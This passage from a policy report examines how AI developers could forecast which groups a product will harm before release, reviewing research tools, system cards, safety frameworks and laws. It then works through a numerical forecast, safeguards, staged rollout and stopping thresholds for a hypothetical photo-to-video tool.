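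People who had used the full tool listed 2.4 more harms than before, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The number hardly changed among those who had used the guide. So the tool seems to teach people to think of more harms, at least for the next few minutes. However, the additional harms did not improve the lists on average, because raters judged them no likelier and no more severe. The seven raters, who were AI researchers and other specialists, also barely agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. If specialists can't agree on which harms are likely, one specialist's "likely" is not a reliable forecast for a developer.

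Warnings based on similar past incidents are also limited by gaps in the incident records, so they will flag fake celebrity videos more readily than compulsive chatbot use. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system meant to choose past cases more carefully. It compares a new product with 2,034 incidents on eight features, including technology, setting and intended users. None of the eight recorded who might be harmed. After 21 people tried the system, the team used their feedback to add 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

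*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) shows how easily an impact assessment can omit who would be harmed. It describes a tool that suggests risks for workshop participants to consider. To generate a new risk, the tool instructs a language model to write a verb, an object and a category in under ten words and to be specific about how the risk arises, but the instruction doesn't require the model to say who would suffer.

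### Lists that nobody has checked

| Study | Who gave the answers | Whom they considered | How they judged likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anticipating Impacts* | 119 EU residents | Characters in their own stories | Not at all |
| *Particip-AI* | 295 Americans | Groups they named themselves | Not at all, though they rated the scale of impact |
| *AHA!* | 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 | People in a prepared list of roles | Not at all |
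| *ECHO* | 251 students and GPT-4 | Four roles in each field | By how many people chose each harm |
| *Farsight* | 42 Google employees | People they named themselves | Seven raters used a four-point scale |

None of these studies compared its list with harms that occurred later. *RiskLens* comes close, because Tang and colleagues tested their system on products from the twenty months after its original data ended. They used a language model to compare the relevance of the suggested incidents with that of incidents from a simpler system, and their system's were rated more relevant in 85% of comparisons. But they did not check whether the products later caused such incidents.

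*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) has a stronger link to the real world because it compares harms listed by language models with those described in news coverage from 30 countries. This comparison still doesn't test foresight, since the models may have been trained on the same news, and newspapers report feared harms as well as actual ones.

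A proper test would count how many of the groups harmed after a release were on lists written before it. It would also have to count the predictions that failed, since a list of 820 harms is bound to include most of the harms that occur.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI's system card for the image generator DALL·E 2, published in April 2022, warned that people could alter a photo to harass, blackmail or exploit someone. Its examples included adding or removing a hijab, putting meat on a vegetarian's plate, and showing a married person holding hands with a stranger. Each involves someone who knows the victim well enough to choose an insult that will hurt, which fits the rule about motivated adversaries. The card doesn't estimate how many people would be harmed this way or which groups they would come from.

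At first, OpenAI did not let users edit photos containing real faces. It lifted that restriction in September 2022, saying that improved safeguards had reduced the danger from deepfakes. A prediction of how often the safeguards would fail, and for whom, would have let outsiders check this claim later.

The system card for GPT-4o was less accurate about who would be at risk. Its passage on emotional reliance suggested that people might form relationships with the model and so need less human contact, "potentially benefiting lonely individuals but possibly affecting healthy relationships". OpenAI identified the right subject a year before reports of delusions became common. But it mentioned lonely people as possible beneficiaries, whereas the user rule puts people with nobody to contradict the chatbot among those in most danger. Both could be true of different lonely people, and OpenAI could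 have followed a sample of them to find out.

In a safety framework, a company sets out the dangers that would make it delay or restrict a model. The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI published in 2025 concentrated on very large disasters. All five covered help with biological weapons, and most covered cyberattacks. Google's also included large-scale manipulation. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was about "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

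Sexual images of a million teenagers would not obviously meet that definition. xAI published its framework in August 2025, four months before it added the image-editing button to X. The framework focuses on malicious use, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and on loss of control over AI. The privacy assessment that rated deepfakes a "low" risk was a separate document. A company can therefore comply fully with its safety framework and still release a tool that harms many people individually.

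Companies can publish much better numbers. OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, along with the share of replies that its clinicians judged unsatisfactory. If it had published a prediction of those rates before releasing a model and the measured rates 90 days later, others could have scored its forecast.

### Which laws require an assessment

European law relies heavily on foresight. Kieslich and colleagues note that the draft EU AI Act repeatedly referred to "reasonably foreseeable risks". Whether a risk counts as foreseeable depends partly on how hard a company has looked for it, so the details of each duty matter.

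| Law | Who must make the assessment | Must it identify the people affected? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems | Yes, by category and group |
| EU AI Act, risk management | Developers of high-risk systems | They must consider under-18s and other vulnerable groups |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Not explicitly |
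| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | It must cover minors and gender-based violence |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, and search engines | Children, by age group and characteristics |
| California and New York companion chatbot laws | Nobody | No, though California gives minors extra protection |

The AI Act's assessment of fundamental rights comes closest to a harm forecast. It must identify the groups a system is likely to affect and the specific harms they may suffer. But it applies to high-risk uses by public services, lenders and some insurers, so an image editor or a companion chatbot for the general public would not normally need one. The requirement was due to begin in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it by up to 16 months.

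The duties for general-purpose models apply to the companies that make the best-known chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to test them and reduce "systemic" risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers. Companies that follow a voluntary code on how to comply must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words. That is more than most laws require, but the code singles out only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

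The most relevant law for Grok's image button was the Digital Services Act. It requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year and before they introduce a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X did so for Grok. Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar rule about significant changes to a service, and the regulator Ofcom opened its own investigation of X in January 2026. Both laws place the duty on the platform, so a small company that sells an undressing app, with no feed and few users, could fall outside the European law entirely.

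The American laws on companion chatbots instead require specific safeguards. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. California adds reminders for users known to be minors and measures against sexual content. From July 2027, it will also require companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services. These laws address two risks that legislators already knew about, suicide and harm to children. They do not require companies to look for others, so a company could comply fully without considering people prone to delusions.

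California also requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides, they would probably not meet this threshold because each would be a separate incident.

### Who pays when nobody looks

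Until a court or regulator acts, the suffering of a woman shown in a fake nude costs the developer little beyond bad publicity, because she usually isn't a customer. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent harm to outsiders worth $10 million. Society gains from it, but if there is only a 10% chance that a court will make the company pay for the harm, the company expects to save $1 million by spending $2 million. The chance would have to exceed 20% before the safeguard paid for itself. (These figures are invented.)

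A company has more reason to protect users than non-users because users are its customers. But someone who talks to a chatbot all night may appear in the company's usage data as an especially loyal user.

Writing a forecast also creates legal risk. The Canadian privacy commissioner could quote xAI's own written assessment against it, while a firm that had never considered the matter could say that the harm took it by surprise. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their predictions vague, or not to make them, unless the law treats a missing forecast as worse than a mistaken one.

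Individual employees have similar reasons not to look for harms. In the early interviews for *Farsight*, none of the six people without a background in responsible AI had thought about harm while writing instructions for a model, and one software engineer admitted to using compliance tools only when forced to. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's release of GPT-2 and then worked at the AI platform Hugging Face, told Hendrix (2023) in *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems* that competition between companies left little incentive to try new ways of releasing models responsibly. She thought that would change only if the laboratories began to coordinate.

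Developers often reply that nobody can anticipate everything. CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, answers that companies use this as a reason not to anticipate anything. The developers' reply is a fair defence when the outcome was truly strange, such as burglars climbing on wheeled bins. It is much weaker for sexual images of women, which had appeared after every earlier tool of this kind.

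Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. Solaiman told Hendrix she feared a licensing system would burden developers who lack billions of dollars to spend on testing. A full survey of teenagers before every minor update would be excessive for any company. But spending on a forecast can scale with the number of people a feature will reach, and X had hundreds of millions of users when the button appeared.

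Companies also have reasons for secrecy. Publishing the wording that gets past a filter would help offenders, and publishing a list of the easiest targets might too. A forecast requires neither, so a company can publish the predicted number of victims in each group and keep the test prompts private or show them only to a regulator. Solaiman argued that nobody should assume a closed system is safer, because outsiders know less about it.

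The hardest objection to answer is that caution can also harm people. When OpenAI allowed people to edit faces again in 2022, it mentioned a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL·E to show patients how they might look after an operation. A ban on all photos of real people would protect a teenager whose yearbook photo might be misused, but it would also stop the surgeon's patients from seeing those previews. The public seems to share this concern. In Mun and colleagues' survey, participants chose a use of AI and described how it could hurt people, and 83% still thought developers should build it. Their opinions were more closely related to the harm of *not* building it than to the harm of building it. A forecast that leaves out the people who would lose from a restriction will therefore persuade few developers and perhaps few voters.

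## A harm forecast worked through before a release

Suppose a company is four months from releasing a tool that turns any uploaded photo into a realistic video. A user types what the person in the photo should do, can add a voice recording, and gets a short clip within a minute. All numbers about the tool, its victims and its safeguards are illustrative, and a real company would have to replace them.

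### What becomes easier, and for whom

The forecast starts with what the tool newly lets ordinary users do. A boy can make a sexual video of a classmate from one yearbook photo, whereas older apps gave him only a still picture. A fraudster can send a pensioner a clip of her grandson begging for bail money. A widower can watch his late wife speak. Listing what stays hard is just as useful. The tool doesn't work live, so it won't help criminals who impersonate executives on video calls, and the company can leave those victims out of the forecast.

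These uses threaten people in all three positions:

| Group | Position | Nearest earlier tool |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolgirls | Depicted | Nudification apps |
| Women in public life | Depicted | Face-swap software and Grok's image button |
| Older adults sent fake pleas | Deceived | Cloned-voice calls |
| Users recreating dead relatives | User | Companion chatbots |

The company chooses the most similar earlier tool by the harm it caused, regardless of its software. It also defines now who belongs to each group. "Schoolgirls" might mean girls aged 13 to 17 in one country, and "women in public life" might mean female politicians, journalists and anyone with more than 10,000 followers. A 16-year-old girl with a popular video channel belongs to both groups, so the company needs a rule that counts her only once.

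The earlier tool supplies a starting rate. Suppose a survey finds that 2% of schoolgirls appear in a fake nude in a year. The 90-day window is about a quarter of a year, and the company expects offenders to use the new tool for 40% of such fakes:

$$0.02 \times 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.002.$$

This figure counts all the harm that people do with the tool, including harm they would otherwise have done with an older app. It is the right one to compare with reports after the release. To judge how much harm the release adds, the company would have to subtract the fakes that offenders would have made anyway.

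### Two rankings of the same four groups

| Group | People | Chance | Severity | Expected victims | Expected harm | Harm per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolgirls | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Women in public life | 50,000 | 0.05 | 3 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 0.15 |
| Older adults sent fake pleas | 5,000,000 | 0.0002 | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.0008 |
| Users recreating dead relatives | 500,000 | 0.004 | 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.008 |
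| Total | | | | 7,500 | 25,500 | |

Schoolgirls rank first in total expected harm, but only because the company rated the harm to each victim as 5 rather than 3. Women in public life rank first per person, at 0.15 compared with 0.01 for schoolgirls, and more of them become victims. The severity scores therefore need as much care as the probabilities.

Some group sizes are also less certain than others. A census gives the number of schoolgirls, but the figure of 5 million older adults is a guess at how many fraudsters will contact. If fraudsters contact 10 million, the expected harm doubles even though each person is no more likely to be fooled.

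If the cases are spread evenly over 90 days, the four groups would have about 22, 28, 11 and 22 a day, in the order of the table. Older adults have the fewest, but if cases are independent, the chance that none of them is harmed on the first day is still only $e^{-11.1}$, or about 1 in 67,000. Across all four groups, there would be a new victim every 17 minutes. The first would be a woman in public life one time in three and an older adult about one time in eight, so the earliest case would be a poor guide here too.

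Real releases usually start more slowly. If the first day brought only a tenth of the average number of cases, the chance that no older adult was harmed that day would be one in three. But all four groups would very probably have victims within the first week.

### Asking forecasters and the people at risk

The company's own staff should not supply these numbers alone. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the standard way to collect estimates from outsiders, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing, and each gives a probability with written reasons, without seeing the others' answers. An organiser then circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high and low estimates, and the experts revise their estimates. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an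 hour.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a two-round version in which each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Letting experts set their own range is meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert had to do this 50 times for a single ransomware model. The video tool needs only eight probability questions, because there are four groups and each is considered with and without the main safeguard.

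Suppose five forecasters put a schoolgirl's chance of harm at 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015, 0.002 and 0.005. The average is 0.002, which gives the 10,000 in the table. The median is 0.0015, which gives 7,500 and a tie with women in public life. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct figure for expected harm because it includes the chance that the highest estimate is right. The company should choose the method before it sees the answers, and publish the whole range. That range reflects only the forecasters' uncertainty about the true chance, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) distinguishes from the variation that would remain even if they knew it, such as that caused by victims clustering around a few offenders.

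Forecasters also need to agree on what a severity of 5 means. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, but small changes to the wording of the severity scale could have moved individual risks across the 10% line. In this forecast, a 5 might mean that a girl leaves her school or needs long treatment.

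People in the exposed groups should help describe each level of severity. They may also know where clips circulate and whether anyone would use a proposed reporting form. The company should pay them at the same rate as the experts, because unpaid consultation favours people with time to spare. Their pay should not depend on what they say or on whether the release goes ahead. It would be wrong to ask 14-year-olds to imagine sexual videos of themselves, so women who left school in the past two years could take their place, along with school counsellors and helpline staff.

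Consultation is much less useful after the decision has been made. A Utah programme temporarily relaxes state rules for companies testing AI, including Doctronic, which uses AI to renew prescriptions. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The board now has a working group that sees proposals before the state approves them.

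A company in a hurry might replace the human experts with language models. Lorenz and Fritz gave models expert roles and had them go through the same rounds. The models' estimates of how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks tracked the true rates closely, with an average error of about 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for the two leading models tested. Newer models may do better, but an error of five points, which hardly matters for a success rate of 50%, is 25 times the 0.2% chance the company is trying to estimate for schoolgirls. The models' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. The models disagreed with human panels most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, and the number of victims is an open-ended count. Models could still help by finding arguments that the human panel missed.

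### A block on faces without consent

The main safeguard under discussion would block uploaded faces unless the person shown has agreed. A user could animate their own photo after a live camera check. To animate anyone else, they would send that person a link, and the tool would wait for approval from someone whose face matches the photo.

The forecasters expect this to prevent 80% of the harm to the first two groups:

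| Group | Expected harm without the block | Expected harm with the block |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolgirls | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Women in public life | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| Older adults sent fake pleas | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Users recreating dead relatives | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 25,500 | 11,500 |

They expect no benefit for the other two groups. Professional fraudsters can put effort into faking an approval, and the dead cannot approve anything, so the company plans to exempt them. A boy could exploit this exemption by claiming that a living classmate is his late sister. Requiring a death certificate to be uploaded would prevent most such false claims, but it would place some burden on people in mourning.

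With the block in place, schoolgirls drop from first to third in total harm. The company's next safeguard should therefore protect older adults or bereaved users. Women in public life still face the most harm per person, at 0.03.

The block would also prevent some legitimate uses, which the table leaves out. A historian couldn't animate a photo of strangers in a crowd, and a family couldn't surprise a grandmother with an animated version of her wedding picture. The company should estimate these losses too.

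### Which uncertainty could change the decision

Suppose the company has time to build only one safeguard before the release, either the block or a permanent on-screen label combined with a daily time limit. The forecasters think the label and time limit would prevent three-quarters of the harm to older adults and half the harm to bereaved users, or 5,000 units in all, compared with the 14,000 that the block prevents.

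The company has also agreed with an outside panel that it will not release the tool if the expected harm with the block is above 15,000. The table below shows the value at which each input, changed on its own, would reverse each decision.

| Input | Estimate | Label and time limit prevent more than the block | Total with the block exceeds 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolgirls' chance | 0.002 | Never | Above 0.0055 |
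| Women in public life's chance | 0.05 | Never | Above 0.17 |
| Older adults' chance | 0.0002 | Above 0.0008 | Above 0.00038 |
| Bereaved users' chance | 0.004 | Above 0.022 | Above 0.0075 |
| Share of harm the block prevents | 80% | Below 29% | Below 60% |

Another survey of schoolgirls might change which group ranks first, but it is unlikely to change which safeguard the company should build. Even if no schoolgirl were at risk, the block would prevent 6,000 units of harm to women in public life, more than the alternative prevents in total.

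The decision to release is much less secure. The total passes 15,000 if the risk to either older adults or bereaved users is a little under twice the estimate. The block does not protect these groups, which looked the least urgent at the start, so any error in their numbers changes the total by the full amount. If the company has money for one more study, it should probably study fake pleas.

The estimate of 80% also needs testing, because some offenders will try more than once. If the block stopped 80% of independent attempts, someone who tried five times would have a 67% chance of getting through at least once. If every offender tried five times, the block would prevent about 5,700 units of harm, barely more than the label and time limit. With six attempts each, it would prevent about 4,600, and the company would have chosen the wrong safeguard. Offenders who give up on the new tool may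 also return to an older app. If a third of them did so and caused the same harm, the block's benefit would fall from 14,000 units to about 9,300.

### Utah's way of loosening oversight

Tests before a release can't settle all of this, so the company gives people access gradually. One model is a pilot that Utah began in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne, with less human review as the evidence builds up.

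The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three stages. In the first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, doctors review prescriptions weekly after the fact. The system reaches this stage only if it agrees with doctors at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that takes a patient out of the automatic process, for example if she is pregnant or under 18. In the third stage, doctors audit at least a tenth of prescriptions each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages slightly differently, with limits of 100 patients in the first and 500 in the second.

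Three features of the Utah programme would carry over well to the video tool. Companies advance "on evidence, not on schedule", so a company that misses a benchmark does not advance, however long it has waited. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after about three months, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and oversight then tightens again, with doctors going back to reviewing every prescription.

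The third feature is Utah's change to Doctronic's agreement. The whole system could originally qualify for the next phase after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, a few very common drugs could have supplied nearly all the evidence for the rest. A video tool has the same problem if thousands of harmless birthday clips are counted as evidence that it is safe for schoolgirls.

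The benchmarks still have to suit the number of people at risk. In a pilot for psychiatric refills run by the company Legion, the Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. But at a million videos a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 bad videos. Even a perfect record on 300 hard-stop cases leaves some doubt, because a system that misses one in 100 would achieve it about 5% of the time.

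Medicine is an easier case in one important way. The patient chose to use the service, and a doctor can judge whether the prescription is sensible. A reviewer who watches a video of a woman dancing cannot tell whether she agreed to it. The company's first stage should therefore include only people who have all given permission:

| Stage | Who can use the tool | Checks | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
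| 1 | 1,000 adults, who may depict only themselves and one another | Staff watch every video before the user receives it | Hired testers get past the block for fewer than 100 of 500 photos |
| 2 | 1% of users, for 30 days | Staff review daily samples, and schools and charities report cases | No group reaches its stopping threshold |
| 3 | Everyone | Monthly samples and outside audits | The company returns to stage 2 if a group reaches its threshold |

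The testers in stage 1 use photos of consenting adults and may try each photo as often as they like for an hour, so the result depends on their persistence as well as on the filter. Human review will also need more staff than the company might expect. TechTarget reports that in early results from the Doctronic pilot, the AI passed 28% of cases to a doctor instead of recommending a renewal.

### When to stop

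A stopping threshold is a number of cases, fixed before the release, at which the company withdraws the tool. If managers wait until reports arrive to choose it, customers will already have signed up, and managers will be strongly tempted to keep the tool available for another week.

If the block works, the forecast for schoolgirls is 400 victims in 90 days among all users. That scales to about 1.3 victims in stage 2, which covers 1% of users for 30 days. If the block fails completely, the stage 2 figure is about 6.7. The company sets the threshold for stopping at five victims. Assuming cases are independent, this threshold would trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time if the block works, and a stop 79% of the time if it fails completely.

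Those odds depend on the company hearing about every case. If it hears about only one in five, it would learn of 1.3 cases on average with a useless block, and the chance of reaching five would fall to about 1%. The tool would almost certainly go on to full release even though the block doesn't work.

Raising the share of cases that become known, by paying for a helpline or giving schools a direct contact, would be better than running a bigger test, because a small test could then give a clear result. Expanding the test to 5% of users would restore the earlier odds, but about 33 girls would become victims during the test if the block had no effect, and about seven even if it worked.

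The company should respond to each case, even before the count reaches the threshold of five. As in Utah, one confirmed sexual video of a child should send the tool back to full human review until the staff know how the video got past the block. This is likely to happen once in stage 2 even if the block works, so the company should tell investors and users to expect it. Someone outside the product team also needs the authority to stop the release. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Doctronic, lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

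### Victims nobody listed

The same contract requires Doctronic to have a plan for "both identified and unknown risks". A forecast can similarly reserve a category for victims outside the named groups. The video tool's list omits teenage boys, even though criminals could use fake sexual videos to extort money from them. A careful reviewer would give boys their own row, but other victims will be people no reviewer thought of.

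The company can still estimate the size of this category. Suppose it predicts that 15% of confirmed cases will fall outside the four groups, and promises to pause and redraw the list if at least 15 of the first 50 do. If the prediction is right, a count that high would occur by chance only about once in 200 releases. The count is meaningful only if the complaint form lets people describe what happened in their own words, because a form with four boxes would push every victim into one of the four groups.

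### Counting victims after 90 days

The company released the tool with the block, so only the second set of numbers, which assumes the block and starts with 400 schoolgirls, can be compared with what happened.

A survey is of little use for a harm this rare. Among 10,000 schoolgirls, about four would be victims, and careless answers could easily outnumber them. The company could instead use two separate lists of cases, as ecologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose schools report 60 victims, an outside audit of the tool's output finds 40, and six girls are on both lists. The audit found six of the schools' 60, or a tenth. If it also found about a tenth of all victims, the total is

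$$\frac{60 \times 40}{6} = 400.$$

The method assumes that being on one list does not make a girl more likely to be on the other. But a video that circulates widely is easier for both schools and auditors to find, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

The company can then give each prediction a Brier score if it wrote the prediction as an event with a probability. For example, it can score "an 80% chance of between 200 and 800 schoolgirl victims" but not "about 400". It should publish the result for each group separately, since an overestimate for one group could otherwise hide an underestimate for another.

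### Three objections

A figure such as 25,500 looks far more exact than it is. If both the chance and the severity for schoolgirls could be three times too high or too low, their expected harm could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 90,000. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly warns that its own probabilities summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. The company should round its totals and print the range beside them. But without the numbers, nobody could have worked out that the choice of safeguard is secure while the decision to release depends heavily on older adults.

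Publishing the forecast might also help offenders choose targets. Naming broad groups tells them little, because anyone who wants to make a sexual video of a classmate already has her in mind. But if tests showed that the block fails most often for one ethnic group, or that fraudsters are most successful with recently widowed people, publishing those details could direct offenders towards them. The company can give the details to a regulator and publish only a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. Once it has fixed the weakness, it can release the document, and readers can check that it is the original.

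The most serious worry is that a company will write whatever forecast justifies the release. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cited a study, co-written by the company's chief executive, in which its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. The figure may well be right, but Utah still had doctors check every renewal at first. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that a March analysis in JAMA Health Forum nevertheless found limited evidence from before the launch and called for independent evaluation. Calling a task routine can also hide a risk. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, argues that renewals are not low-risk, because a patient's condition or other medicines may have changed.

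Outside forecasters help keep a company's harm forecast from being too optimistic, as does Utah's rule that regulators must approve any benchmark a company proposes. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm, which makes underestimating that harm more expensive.

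The company can also tie the stopping threshold to the forecast, for example by committing to withdraw the tool when confirmed victims reach twice the number it predicted. If it expects 400 schoolgirl victims but claims 100 to get approval, it will have to stop at 200, well before the 90 days are over. If it claims 1,000 to give itself room, the total with the block rises from 11,500 to 14,500, just below the limit for releasing the tool.
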